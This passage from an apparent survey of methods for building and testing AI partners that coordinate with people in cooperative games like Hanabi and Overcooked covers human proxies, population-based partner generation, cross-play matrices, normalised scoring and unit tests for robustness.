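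Each proxy then started as an exact copy of its clone and improved by playing with itself for five billion steps. The training method, *HDR-IPPO* (human-data-regularised independent proximal policy optimisation), minimises

$$\mathcal L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{IPPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}\big).$$

The first term is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning method in which each player learns from its own observations. The second penalises differences from the clone. Here λ ranges from 0 (only self-play) to 1 (only imitation), so its values are not comparable with the weights in piKL.

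HDR-IPPO also reverses the direction of the divergence used in piKL, so the penalty is high when the proxy stops making moves that the clone makes often, rather than when it makes moves that the clone rarely makes. If the clone chooses a move 15% of the time and the proxy only 0.1%, that move alone adds 0.15 × ln 150, or 0.75, to the divergence. This should help to preserve less common human habits, but it also discourages the proxy from dropping the clone's blunders, and only the reward for scoring points removes them.

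| Proxy | Weight λ | Average score, clone | Average score, proxy | Zero-score games, clone | Zero-score games, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, first | 0.30 | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.42% | 0.10% |
| Two players, second | 0.20 | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.70% | 0.04% |
| Three players, first | 0.10 | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.82% | 0.34% |
| Three players, second | 0.15 | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.02% | 0.20% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the zero-score games. The two-player proxies now play about as well as the people in the records, who averaged 23.09, while the three-player proxies still score about two points lower.

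It is less clear that a human proxy should almost never lose. The lowest scores in the human game records are 1 in two-player games and 2 in three-player games. With nearly 150,000 games recorded, people surely lost some, so the collection probably omits lost games. The researchers therefore had no human failure rate to match, and the proxies may be more reliable test partners than the players on the site.

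### Checking that the proxies still play like people

Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies in three ways, the most direct of which was to have them predict human moves in games held out of training. Reinforcement learning lowered accuracy from 67% to 63% in two-player games and from 51% to 44% in three-player games. Cross-entropy loss rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with two players and from 0.54 to 0.62 with three. This drop in predictive performance is modest for such a large gain in reliability. In many positions a person could reasonably make several moves, and the move the person actually made was among the two-player proxies' four most probable moves 95% of the time.

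A separate two-player experiment isolates the effect of the weight λ. The researchers trained eight agents from one clone, changing only λ, and had each play 5,000 games with a copy of itself. The table gives most of the results.

| Weight λ | Human moves predicted correctly | Perfect games | Zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 1,599 | 0 |
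| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone predicted 67.4% of moves. The agent started as this clone, but without the penalty it lost most of what it had learned from people. It played reliably with a copy of itself but badly with the clone. With a penalty weight of 0.30, the agent kept nearly all of the clone's accuracy and lost only 3 games in 5,000.

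The second check paired the proxies with the original clones. In the three-player game, one clone averaged 7.19 with two of its own copies but 18.92 with two proxies. An agent trained without the penalty averaged only 6.93 with two proxies, so the proxies do not score well with just any partner. The proxies and the clones therefore still share conventions. The check cannot show that the clones had learned the right conventions, because the clones come from the same records and the training penalised the proxies for differing from the clones.

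For the third check, the researchers compared the proxies with the game records on two measures of behaviour. *Information per play* is the average share of a card's two attributes, colour and rank, that a player knows when playing it. *Communicativeness* is how often a player gives a hint when one is available. In the two-player records, information per play was 0.44 and communicativeness was 0.47. The figures were 0.43 and 0.45 for the first proxy, and 0.44 and 0.48 for the second. The three-player figures also agreed to within 0.03.

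Such close agreement is reassuring but weak evidence, because neither measure captures what a hint means. An agent could hint as often as humans do, and so score perfectly on communicativeness, but still be a terrible partner because it used the hint for "play this card" to mean "discard it".

The researchers also reviewed one two-player game move by move and judged that the proxies followed the written conventions 88% of the time. They describe the eight errors as human-like and mostly caused by confusing one convention with another. That is plausible for several of them. In three others, the same player failed to play a blue 3 that its partner had already signalled was playable. An experienced person might do that once, but doing it three times in a row seems more like a gap in what the proxy learned.

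### The hosted test

A developer with unlimited access to the proxies could train an agent to exploit their quirks, as can happen with a cloned cook in Overcooked. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore keep the proxies on their own server. Participants register an evaluation in advance and receive a key that allows one run of 1,000 games for each number of players. The agent sees only what a player would see, and its seat varies from game to game. An optional second part tests how well the agent predicts human moves in unpublished games.

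The researchers released 3,079 games for participants to use, about 2% of the total. Their own entries that learned from human play used 1,000 training games for each number of players. The two-player results follow.

| Method | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
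| HDR-IPPO | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with written conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning scored highest without using any human data. It starts from the literal meaning of hints, which a human-like partner can also use. An agent that learns from a small set of games only partly learns most conventions. HDR-IPPO, the method that produced the proxies, averaged only 12.76 with 1,000 games to learn from. Fictitious co-play needed 144 saved self-play partners to reach 14.01.

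The clone predicted people's actions better than any other entry, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.86, but had the lowest score. The best response to a clone scored 17 points higher than the clone, despite a loss of 10.82. Predicting what people do and playing well with them are different abilities, at least when data are this scarce.

Hosting does not completely prevent an agent from learning the proxies' quirks. A reference agent, trained as a best response to a clone of the entire collection, averaged 22.59 with the proxies, almost the same as the 22.76 that the proxies averaged with themselves. An outsider with enough games from the same site could presumably do something similar.

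### Language models and other newer entries

The DeepSeek-R1 result dates from early 2025. That model chose every move itself, played only 100 games, and scored zero in at least half of them. Chirra and colleagues had newer language models write programs that play on their own, and tested these programs with the same two-player proxies in late 2026. They also used the Will-Hanabi bot, which hobbyists programmed to follow the H-group conventions, the written system that hanab.live players use. In some runs, the language models received a description of the first level of these conventions.

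| Agent | With the human proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| High-entropy self-play | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| Claude Opus 5, with conventions | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 18.17 | 20.25 |
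| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

These figures come from a separate run of 1,024 games per pairing. The two tables are not directly comparable, because the proxies scored about a point higher with themselves than in 2025, and off-belief learning scored more than a point lower with the proxies. The improvement over DeepSeek-R1 is still clear, but some of it must come from using the models differently, since a program can go through many rounds of trial games before the test.

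The hybrids scored highest with both kinds of partner. Each is a recurrent network trained by self-play with an extra penalty for differing from the language model's program. The method is close to HDR-IPPO, but with the program in place of the human clone. The result suggests that a developer could build convention-following test partners for a game with good written guides but few game records, although these partners would follow the guide more strictly than people do.

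High-entropy self-play is a contrasting approach that strongly rewards randomness during training. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that this makes separate runs settle on compatible ways to play. In the tests by Chirra and colleagues, agents trained this way averaged 24.43 with agents from other runs but 11.64 with the human proxies, so their compatibility with one another had not brought them closer to human conventions.

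### How varied the proxies are

The two-player test uses only two proxies, which can reasonably be counted as little more than one partner because they learned from the same games, their networks differ mainly in size, and they play well together. Dizdarević and colleagues interpret the consistent scores between proxies as a sign that they reached compatible strategies. This consistency is good evidence that training was stable, but a test population also needs partners whose strategies conflict, as some people's do.

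All the records also come from one community. The researchers reply that the H-group conventions are not a single strategy, because players learn a collection of techniques, combine them during a game and use more of them as they improve. The data therefore contain a variety of styles, and a proxy with a memory could in principle recognise a partner's level and respond to it. But the researchers did not measure how much of that variety the proxies reproduce, and self-play rewards a proxy for settling on habits that suit its own copy.

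The results with the Will-Hanabi bot show how much scores can depend on the choice of partner, even within this community. Off-belief learning scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1 with the proxies (19.70 to 19.34) but far lower with the bot (5.19 to 14.87). Telling Fable the conventions raised its score with the bot by more than five points but did not help with the proxies. Perhaps the proxies can still play well with partners who ignore the conventions, while the bot interprets every hint strictly according to them. Real hanab.live players could resemble either, so a developer who tested with only one would not know whether the result applied to them.

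The proxies are trained only on hanab.live games, so they don't represent players from elsewhere. The average two-player score in the hanab.live records is 23.09, compared with 15.88 on BoardGameArena, though some of the difference arises because the hanab.live records appear to leave out lost games. An agent could do well with these proxies and still confuse a casual player who has never read a list of conventions. Separate proxies for the two sites would improve the test, and would probably add more variety than a third network trained on hanab.live games.

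Dizdarević and colleagues did not test the proxies with people. They call such a test the ultimate validation and leave it for future work. They suggest having participants play with both proxies and other people, then comparing the scores and experiences.

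## Building varied partners without human data

Carroll and colleagues took their results as evidence that agents should learn from human play, but they raised another possible explanation. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with one meets a wider range of situations. If that variety explains the benefit, the clone would not need to resemble a person, and developers could build useful partners without recording human play.

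### The case against imitation

Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because of two of their own results. Population-based training should make agents more robust than self-play does, yet agents trained this way had the same trouble. Their planners also did badly with the wrong partner, even though they could act sensibly from any position.

Neither result is conclusive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out that agents trained together in a population tend to end up playing alike, so the population-based agents may have trained with partners that varied little. A planner that can handle any position may still use only one model of what its partner will do next.

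Carroll and colleagues proposed a better experiment in which one agent is trained to play in arbitrary kitchens. Such an agent might need general ways of coordinating, even if it only played with itself. Zhang and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues trained such an agent in 2025 and found that it could coordinate effectively with people.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether varied surroundings are enough. They used a simple game with two goals, in which two agents earn points by standing on the same one. A self-play agent trained with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners, none of which came from human data.

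Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, take the argument furthest, reasoning that an agent that coordinates well with infinitely many different partners will also coordinate well with people. For a finite population, they derive a lower limit on the agent's score with a person, which holds if some partner in the population plays enough like that person.

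A simple calculation shows how close the match may need to be. Suppose that in every situation the total variation distance between the partner's action probabilities and the person's is at most ε, and that scores lie between 0 and *M*. Over a game of *T* steps, the agent's average scores with the two can differ by at most

$$M\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big].$$

In a 400-step game of Overcooked, an ε of 0.001 allows a difference of up to 33% of *M*. An ε of 0.01 allows up to 98%, so the limit guarantees almost nothing. These are worst cases, and many small differences, such as pausing for one step, barely lower the score. But we can't tell from this argument alone whether a varied population is varied enough. Establishing that depends on how developers create the variety and on tests with people.

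### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues used the simplest method. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in random seed, and got 96 partners by saving three versions of each: one before training, one when it reached half its final score, and one at the end. They meant the different seeds to produce different conventions, and the saved versions, or *checkpoints*, to produce different levels of skill.

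They then froze the partners and trained a new agent as a best response to all of them. Since the partners could not change, the new agent had to do all the adapting.

The checkpoints mattered a great deal. The table shows average deliveries in a 540-step game with partners new to the agent.

| Test partner | Fictitious co-play | Without early checkpoints | Without early checkpoints, but with varied networks |
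|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

This fits the idea that noise helps, because a third of the training partners were untrained networks that act roughly at random. But the comparison removed the untrained and half-trained partners together, so it cannot show which of them made the difference.

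In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents in different kitchens. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with the self-play, population-based or clone-trained agents (p < .001 in each case). Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the other three.

This may be partly because people stood still for much of the game, which self-play agents rarely encounter in training. The fictitious co-play agent was also the only one that divided its work almost equally between two pots, as people do.

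The study by Strouse and colleagues is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, but weaker evidence that human data has little to offer. They recorded only five games per kitchen and used half the data for the training clone, about 6,000 decisions. Each of Carroll and colleagues' clones had three times as many. In Liang and colleagues' later study, the clone-trained agent scored higher with people than the fictitious co-play agent, especially in the more complex kitchen.

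Strouse and colleagues also expect that harder games might need an unrealistically large population. They warn that agents trained without human data may make poor partners if the way people approach a task does not match the task's reward.

### Why a half-trained agent is not a beginner

Fictitious co-play treats an early checkpoint as a less skilled player. Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, tested that assumption in Overcooked. They found that self-play agents do not learn in the same pattern as people, and that a partly trained agent behaves very differently from a low-skilled person.

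A person who has read the instructions knows from the start that someone has to serve the soup, and mostly struggles with the controls and timing, whereas a half-trained network may move without pausing but never have learned to serve.

The difference between early checkpoints and human beginners may not matter much in training, where the agent learns to take over when any partner leaves work undone. It matters more in a test. A developer who has tested an agent only with early checkpoints should not report that it works well with beginners, even if it did well.

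### Rewarding partners for being different

Random seeds leave variety to chance. Zhao and colleagues instead reward it. In their method, maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), each partner learns from the reward

$$r_t-\alpha\log\bar\pi(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where π̄ is the average policy of the *n* partners and α sets the size of the bonus. With natural logarithms, an action that the population takes half the time adds 0.69α, and one that it takes 5% of the time adds 3.0α. Partners therefore gain by doing what the others rarely do.

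The bonus raises the entropy of the average policy, which takes little compute to calculate because it doesn't require comparing every pair of partners. However, a noisy population can earn the same bonus as a varied one. Suppose one partner always goes left and another always goes right. Their average policy is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Two identical partners that each toss a coin at every step have the same average policy, so they earn the same bonus.

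This seems to have happened in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In Counter Circuit, the entropy rose from 0.99 without the bonus to 1.791 at the largest weights they tried, almost exactly the 1.792 that comes from choosing evenly among all six actions. Five partners that each had one fixed action per situation could reach at most ln 5, or 1.61, so the individual partners must have been acting partly at random.

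When training the final agent, Zhao and colleagues choose a partner more often the worse the agent plays with it. With five partners and the simplest version of their rule, the agent would meet the hardest partner in a third of its games and the easiest in one in 15. This stops the agent from improving its average score by playing well only with easy partners.

When paired with people, the MEP agent scored higher on average than agents trained by four other methods, and about as high as two people playing together. The comparison was not entirely even, because Zhao and colleagues took the self-play and population-based scores from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study, and their version of fictitious co-play used 10 seeds instead of 32. Still, Liang and colleagues also found that MEP did better with people than fictitious co-play did.

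### Incompatible partners that do not sabotage the game

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* argues against measuring variety by actions, because two chefs can take different routes to the same pot and still work well together. Its method, CoMeDi, counts two conventions as different only if a player following one scores badly with a player following the other.

CoMeDi trains partners one after another. Each new partner π_n maximises

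$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where π\* is the earlier partner with which it scores highest. The first term rewards good play with its own copy, and the second penalises good play with π\*.

Those two terms alone encourage cheating. A chef could begin each game by putting a plate in an odd place, and its own copy would respond by picking the plate up. If the plate stays where it is, the partner is not a copy, and the chef can ruin the game on purpose. The researchers call this signal a *handshake*. The two partners would count as incompatible even if they cooked in the same way.

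The third term, *mixed-play*, removes the incentive to sabotage. The game begins with a random mixture of moves from play with a copy and play with π\*. At an unannounced moment it switches to ordinary play with a copy, and only the reward after the switch counts towards this term. An odd opening no longer proves that the partner is a stranger, so sabotage now reduces the reward.

The researchers demonstrated this in a game where two players move along a line and score by landing on the same spot. Without mixed-play, a player deliberately ended the game by stepping off the line in 16% of games with the earlier partner, compared with none with mixed-play. But if the weight β was too high, the new partner copied the old one in 24% of games.

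In the Coordination Ring study with 25 people, the CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68 points. The version without mixed-play averaged 2.48, an agent trained with partners that differed only in their actions averaged 2.24, and the self-play agent averaged 2.08. People paired with an expert human player averaged 3.25.

Preventing sabotage is even more important when the partners are used for testing. If a partner sabotages any agent that doesn't perform its handshake, nearly every agent paired with it would fail the test, however well the agent played.

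### Partners with hidden preferences

All the partners so far try to earn as many points as they can. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* shows that such partners can all settle on the same strategy. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, players can make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner that fictitious co-play produced there made only onion soup. The agent trained with these partners then put onions into pots where a new partner had started tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

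A person might still prefer tomatoes, or just happen to start with them. The researchers' method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), therefore gives each partner its own goals:

1. The designer lists events that a player might care about, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup.
2. The program draws a random weight for each event. The partner's hidden reward is the sum of the weights for the events that occur.
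3. The partner learns to maximise its hidden reward, while a teammate learns to maximise the real score.
4. The program keeps the partners whose event counts differ most from one another and discards near-duplicates.
5. The final agent trains with these partners and an equal number of MEP partners, 36 in all.

The researchers prove that any fixed way of playing is a best response under some hidden reward. This result is of limited help because a reward of zero for everything already satisfies it, by making all ways of playing equally good. In practice, the partners' behavior depends on the designer's list of events. If nothing on the list concerns where a chef stands, for instance, the method is unlikely to produce one who avoids being crowded.

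A good list can improve scores greatly. The researchers wrote test partners with fixed habits that did not occur among the training partners. When paired with a partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the HSP agent averaged 277.9 points in Distant Tomato, compared with 15.6 for fictitious co-play and 20.1 for MEP.

They also recruited 60 people, 12 for each of five kitchens. People first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then tried to score as highly as possible. The HSP agent was the clear favourite in free play. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot already partly filled with them. Despite this flexibility, it did almost as well as fictitious co-play when people preferred onions, averaging 340 points compared with 344.

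Tests with the cloned partner alone would not have shown part of this advantage. In Counter Circuit, the HSP and MEP agents scored about the same with the clone (around 107 and 110), but HSP was significantly better with people. HSP passed onions across the counter more often, a tactic that works only if the partner picks them up.

The state-blocking method of Kang and colleagues also changes the partner's reward, by penalising partners for entering certain states. Their agent collided with people less often per delivery than the agents it was compared with, which suggests that training with deliberately suboptimal partners can teach an agent to stay out of the way.

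### Noisily rational partners

Another approach starts from *Boltzmann rationality*, a standard model of human error in psychology and economics. It assumes that people usually choose well and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In this model, the probability of a whole sequence of actions grows exponentially with the reward it earns.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, explain that people repeat their mistakes, but this model treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Suppose someone can walk to work by three routes and takes a slightly longer one four days in a row. The model still predicts that they will take the shortest route on the fifth day.

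Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the same rule to policies instead of individual sequences:

$$p(\pi)\propto e^{\kappa J(\pi)},$$

where J(π) is the policy's expected return and κ sets how rational people are. In Overcooked, a policy that earns one more soup (20 points) is *e*^(20κ) times as likely, or 2.7 times if κ is 0.05. A player draws one policy and keeps it, so an inefficient habit persists.

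There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train one network that takes the situation and a list of random numbers *z*. Each *z* produces a different policy, as in GAMMA, but the training needs no recorded games. The training rewards high scores and variety among the policies. To predict a particular person, the model infers from their moves which policies fit.

The researchers tested the new model on recorded human games in three Overcooked kitchens. The standard Boltzmann model and a self-play agent predicted people's moves no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate human data, although it was given less than three minutes of each player's gameplay.

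That accuracy comes partly from watching the person and correcting for what they do. A tester who draws partners at random gets the policies without that correction, and the prediction test does not measure whether those policies occur in the same proportions as among people.

Agents trained with the random policies did better with a human proxy than agents trained with the standard Boltzmann model, and came close to matching the clone-trained agent. This is encouraging because the clone-trained agent may benefit from quirks it shares with the proxy. But Laidlaw and Dragan did not test the agents with people. Their model also assumes that players are close to optimal, so it may describe weak players poorly.

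### Partners with human reaction times and perception

Simmons and colleagues built partners for their spacecraft-landing game, a version of Lunar Lander. These partners try to earn the same reward as everyone else but have some of the physical limits of people.

Published studies of human reactions and perception supplied the limits:

- **Reaction delay.** The partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, and its commands take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect.
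- **Recovery period.** After starting an action, the partner needs 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can start another. Each press lasts at least 80 milliseconds.
- **Perceptual thresholds.** The partner does not notice a change in speed of less than about 7% to 11%, or a change in tilt of less than about 4.5% to 8%. Small changes add up until it notices them.

Each of the 45 training partners has its own average delays and sensitivity. The delays also vary from moment to moment, and an occasional long delay represents a lapse in attention. Each partner first learns to land the craft alone under its own limits. Simmons and colleagues then freeze its policy and let it control only the side thrusters while the agent learns to work with it.

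In the preliminary comparison with 20 people, the limited partners were closer to human play than the unlimited programs on 15 of the 22 measures. The lengths of their side-thruster presses overlapped with people's by 73%, while those of the unlimited programs did not overlap with people's. The limited partners' tilt at the end of a flight was also close to people's, although no limit directly applies to tilt.

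On other measures, the limited partners were less like people than the unlimited programs were. People and the unlimited programs left both controls alone 45% of the time, but the limited partners did so only 31% of the time. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, compared with 131 for the limited partners and 146 for the unlimited programs. Slowing a program's perception and actions evidently does not make it wait as long as a person does. The people and programs in this comparison all flew alone, so it cannot show whether the partners respond to a teammate as people do.

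Agents trained with the limited partners averaged 203.4 points with new partners of the same kind and 266.6 with partners made in three other ways. Agents trained by the other methods averaged 20 to 48 points less with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind they trained with, although the smallest of these drops could be due to chance. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that their own partners were the hardest for every agent, which made it easier for their agents to score higher with the other kinds.

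A fairer comparison uses only partners of kinds that neither agent had trained with. In that comparison, Simmons and colleagues' agents scored within five points of those trained by fictitious co-play and population-based training, and neither difference was statistically significant. Training with slow, imprecise partners therefore did not make the agents worse at playing with competent programs. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study to test whether it makes them better at playing with people.

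### Missing and irrelevant strategies

Artificial populations can look varied and still leave out an ordinary way of sharing the work. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with two partners that only load the pot and two that only plate and serve. With the serving partners, a self-play agent never put an onion in the pot, so the team could not cook anything. Agents trained by fictitious co-play and MEP also kept to plating and did little when their partner was already doing it. The paper's own agent added about five onions per game. It isn't unusual for a person to prefer serving, and a developer could write such a partner in an afternoon.

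More variety does not necessarily fix this. Zhang and colleagues measured how much eight partners' actions differ in the same situation, after subtracting each partner's own randomness, so that identical partners acting randomly would score zero.

| Method | Variety among partners, average of five kitchens | Variety between the two most similar partners in any kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |
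| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.299 | 0.089 |

By this measure, Zhang and colleagues' partners were the least varied on average, yet the agent trained with them scored highest with 73 people. This shows that a high figure does not guarantee good coordination, but not that less variety is better, because the agent had other advantages, including training in many kitchens. MEP's lowest figure, from Forced Coordination, means that two of its eight partners were almost identical despite the bonus for being different.

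Too much variety can also hurt. Laidlaw and Dragan note that it is hard to give a population enough variety to prepare an agent for people without adding partners that are impossible to cooperate with. And even if people do fall within the range of the training partners, the agent may not learn to work with them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that an agent's average score across a population can rise while it still fails with particular partners.

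### What each kind of partner is good for in a test

These methods mostly produce partners for training. Testers can also use these partners, as long as the agent has not trained with them, but each kind tests something different.

| Kind of partner | What it can reveal about the agent | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents from separate seeds | Whether it depends on one arbitrary convention | They may all choose the same high-scoring strategy |
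| Early checkpoints | Whether it copes with a partner who is idle, erratic or leaves work unfinished | They do not represent human beginners |
| Maximum-entropy partners | Whether it recovers from unexpected moves and positions | Some of the variety may be noise |
| CoMeDi partners | Whether it can switch between conflicting conventions | People may not use these conventions |
| Partners with hidden preferences | Whether it follows a partner who wants something other than the highest score | The designer has to think of the preferences |
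| Noisily rational partners | Whether it adapts to steady, slightly inefficient habits | They may represent weak players poorly |
| Partners with human-like limits | Whether it relies on superhuman speed or precision | They vary less than people do |

A failure with any of these partners is worth investigating, but none of the methods shows how many people prefer tomatoes or react slowly. Even a small set of records of human play could help a tester estimate how common each style is, without training a model to imitate anyone.

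## Choosing test partners and scoring the agent

After collecting possible test partners, a developer has to choose which ones to use and how to score the agent from the games. Both choices can distort the result. An agent may look good because its test partners resemble those it trained with, or look bad because no player could have scored well with the test partners.

### The cross-play matrix

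A *cross-play matrix* gives the average score for each pair of agents. In this invented example, a developer has trained the same kind of Overcooked agent from three random seeds. The row shows which agent controls the first chef, and the column shows which controls the second.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 200 | 190 | 20 |
| Seed 2 | 180 | 210 | 30 |
| Seed 3 | 10 | 40 | 190 |

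The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other six numbers are cross-play scores. For *S* agents, the gap between the two averages is

$$\frac1S\sum_{i}J(\pi_i,\pi_i)-\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(\pi_i,\pi_j).$$

Here the difference is 200 − 78, or 122 points, so the agents depend on habits that their partners do not always share. The separate entries are more informative than the averages, since no pair scores close to 78. Seeds 1 and 2 play well together but neither can play with seed 3, which suggests two conventions. Seeds 1 and 2 also score 190 or 180 depending on which agent controls which chef, so a tester should run both arrangements.

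Real gaps between self-play and cross-play scores can be larger. Kang and colleagues used a game in which four agents on a small grid must each reach a different goal. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents trained from other random seeds. There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals, so separate training runs seldom settle on the same assignment. Fictitious co-play raised the cross-play score only to 236, while Kang and colleagues' method reached 957.

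In a pre-release test, the columns should also include partners made in other ways. Kang and colleagues report separate results for copies of the agent, other seeds, agents trained by other methods, human proxies and real people.

The matrix can also show whether each partner adds something to the test. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for training and testing agents with unfamiliar partners, trains a best response to each test partner and then pairs every best response with every partner. If scores are high only on the diagonal, where each best response plays with the partner it was trained for, each partner requires a different way of playing. If one best response does well with five partners, those five mostly test the same ability. In the library's own set of partners, scores were generally higher on the diagonal, but some groups of partners, especially those trained by the same method,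 could share a best response.

### Comparing a score with the best possible

Suppose an agent earns 60 points with a slow cook and 120 with a fast one. It seems to play better with the fast cook. But if the best possible teammate would earn 80 with the slow cook and 240 with the fast one, the agent achieves 75% of what is possible with the slow cook and only 50% with the fast one. The *best-response-normalised* score is this ratio:

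$$\frac{J(\pi_A,\pi_B)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_B),\pi_B)},$$

where BR(π_B) is the best response to partner π_B. Subtracting instead of dividing gives the *regret*, the number of points the agent fails to earn, which is 20 with the slow cook and 120 with the fast one. Regret is the safer figure for very weak partners. If the best possible result with a partner is one soup, a single delivery moves the ratio from 0 to 100%.

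Nobody can calculate an exact best response in a game as large as Overcooked, so researchers train an agent with the partner and use its score as an estimate of the best possible score. This estimate can be too low. In the *JaxAHT* experiments, agents trained with varied populations sometimes outscored the agent trained specifically for a partner. The researchers think some partners are hard to learn from alone, and skills learned with other partners help. A low estimate makes the agent under test look better than it is. If the true best score is 200 and the estimate is 150, an agent that earns 135 appears to reach 90% of the maximum when it reaches only 68%. A simple remedy is to raise the estimate whenever any agent beats it. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) also does this.

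Even an exact best response sets a hard standard, because it suits its partner from the first move. An agent that has to cope with many partners must first work out which one it has, and *ConventionPlay* (2026) notes that it may therefore score less than a specialist. Wang and colleagues give an extreme case in which two players each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose differently. If one partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no agent can average more than 50% across the two, even though a best response to either one always succeeds. A tester can find a more realistic ceiling by training one agent with all the test partners and reporting its score next to the others.

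### Unit tests for unusual partners and situations

A game score averages over everything that happened, so a specific mistake can go unnoticed. Programmers address a similar problem with *unit tests*, which run a piece of software on one chosen input and check for the right answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, by Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), applies this idea to Overcooked.

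Knott and colleagues first tried testing their agents with people, but players differed so much that a useful result would have taken a huge sample. Instead, they listed situations that might confuse an agent and turned each into a starting position where the right action is obvious. To find more, they watched the trained agents and played with them, sometimes in deliberately odd ways. They dropped situations with several reasonable responses. Each test has several versions with slightly different positions, because an irrelevant detail can change what a learned agent does. An agent's score is the share of attempts it passes over 50 runs.

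| What is unusual | Situation | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| The kitchen | The agent is holding something useless | Put it down |
| The kitchen | The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Play as normal |
| The partner | The partner is blocking a dispenser | Take the object from a counter instead |
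| The partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down |
| The partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move |
| The partner, over time | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |
| The partner, over time | The partner moves at random | Take over the partner's jobs |

Knott and colleagues used these tests to compare three ways of making agents more robust: training with a better model of people, training with a population of partners, and starting training games from positions that people had reached. The better model was a planning program with adjustable habits such as pausing, looking ahead and giving way. For comparison, they also measured each agent's average reward with 20 held-out partners, 10 clones and 10 planners.

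| Change in training | Effect on the unit tests | Effect on average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start from positions in human games | Mostly better | None with clones, lower with planners |
| One planner instead of one clone | Better in unusual kitchens, but not if training already used varied starts | Almost none |
| 20 clones instead of one | Better | Better |
| 20 planners instead of one | None or worse | None or worse |
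| 10 clones and 10 planners instead of 20 clones | Little overall | Much better |

The last row shows how the choice of test partners can make an agent look better than it is. The agent that did so well with the held-out partners had trained with an equal mixture of clones and planners, and the held-out partners were also an equal mixture of the two. All of the agent's gain in reward came from one of the four kitchens.

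Training with the planners as a population may have hurt the agent because they were too varied to learn from. Knott and colleagues trained a separate agent with each planner, and these agents differed greatly in both reward and test scores, which fits that explanation. They consider their conclusions about the training methods preliminary. Their main finding is that reward and unit tests often give conflicting results.

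Average reward and test results differ most for the simulated partners themselves, which also took the tests. The best clones and the planners fitted to human games had similar average rewards, 71.8 and 77.7, but the clones passed only 21% of the tests with unusual kitchens, while the planners passed 81%.

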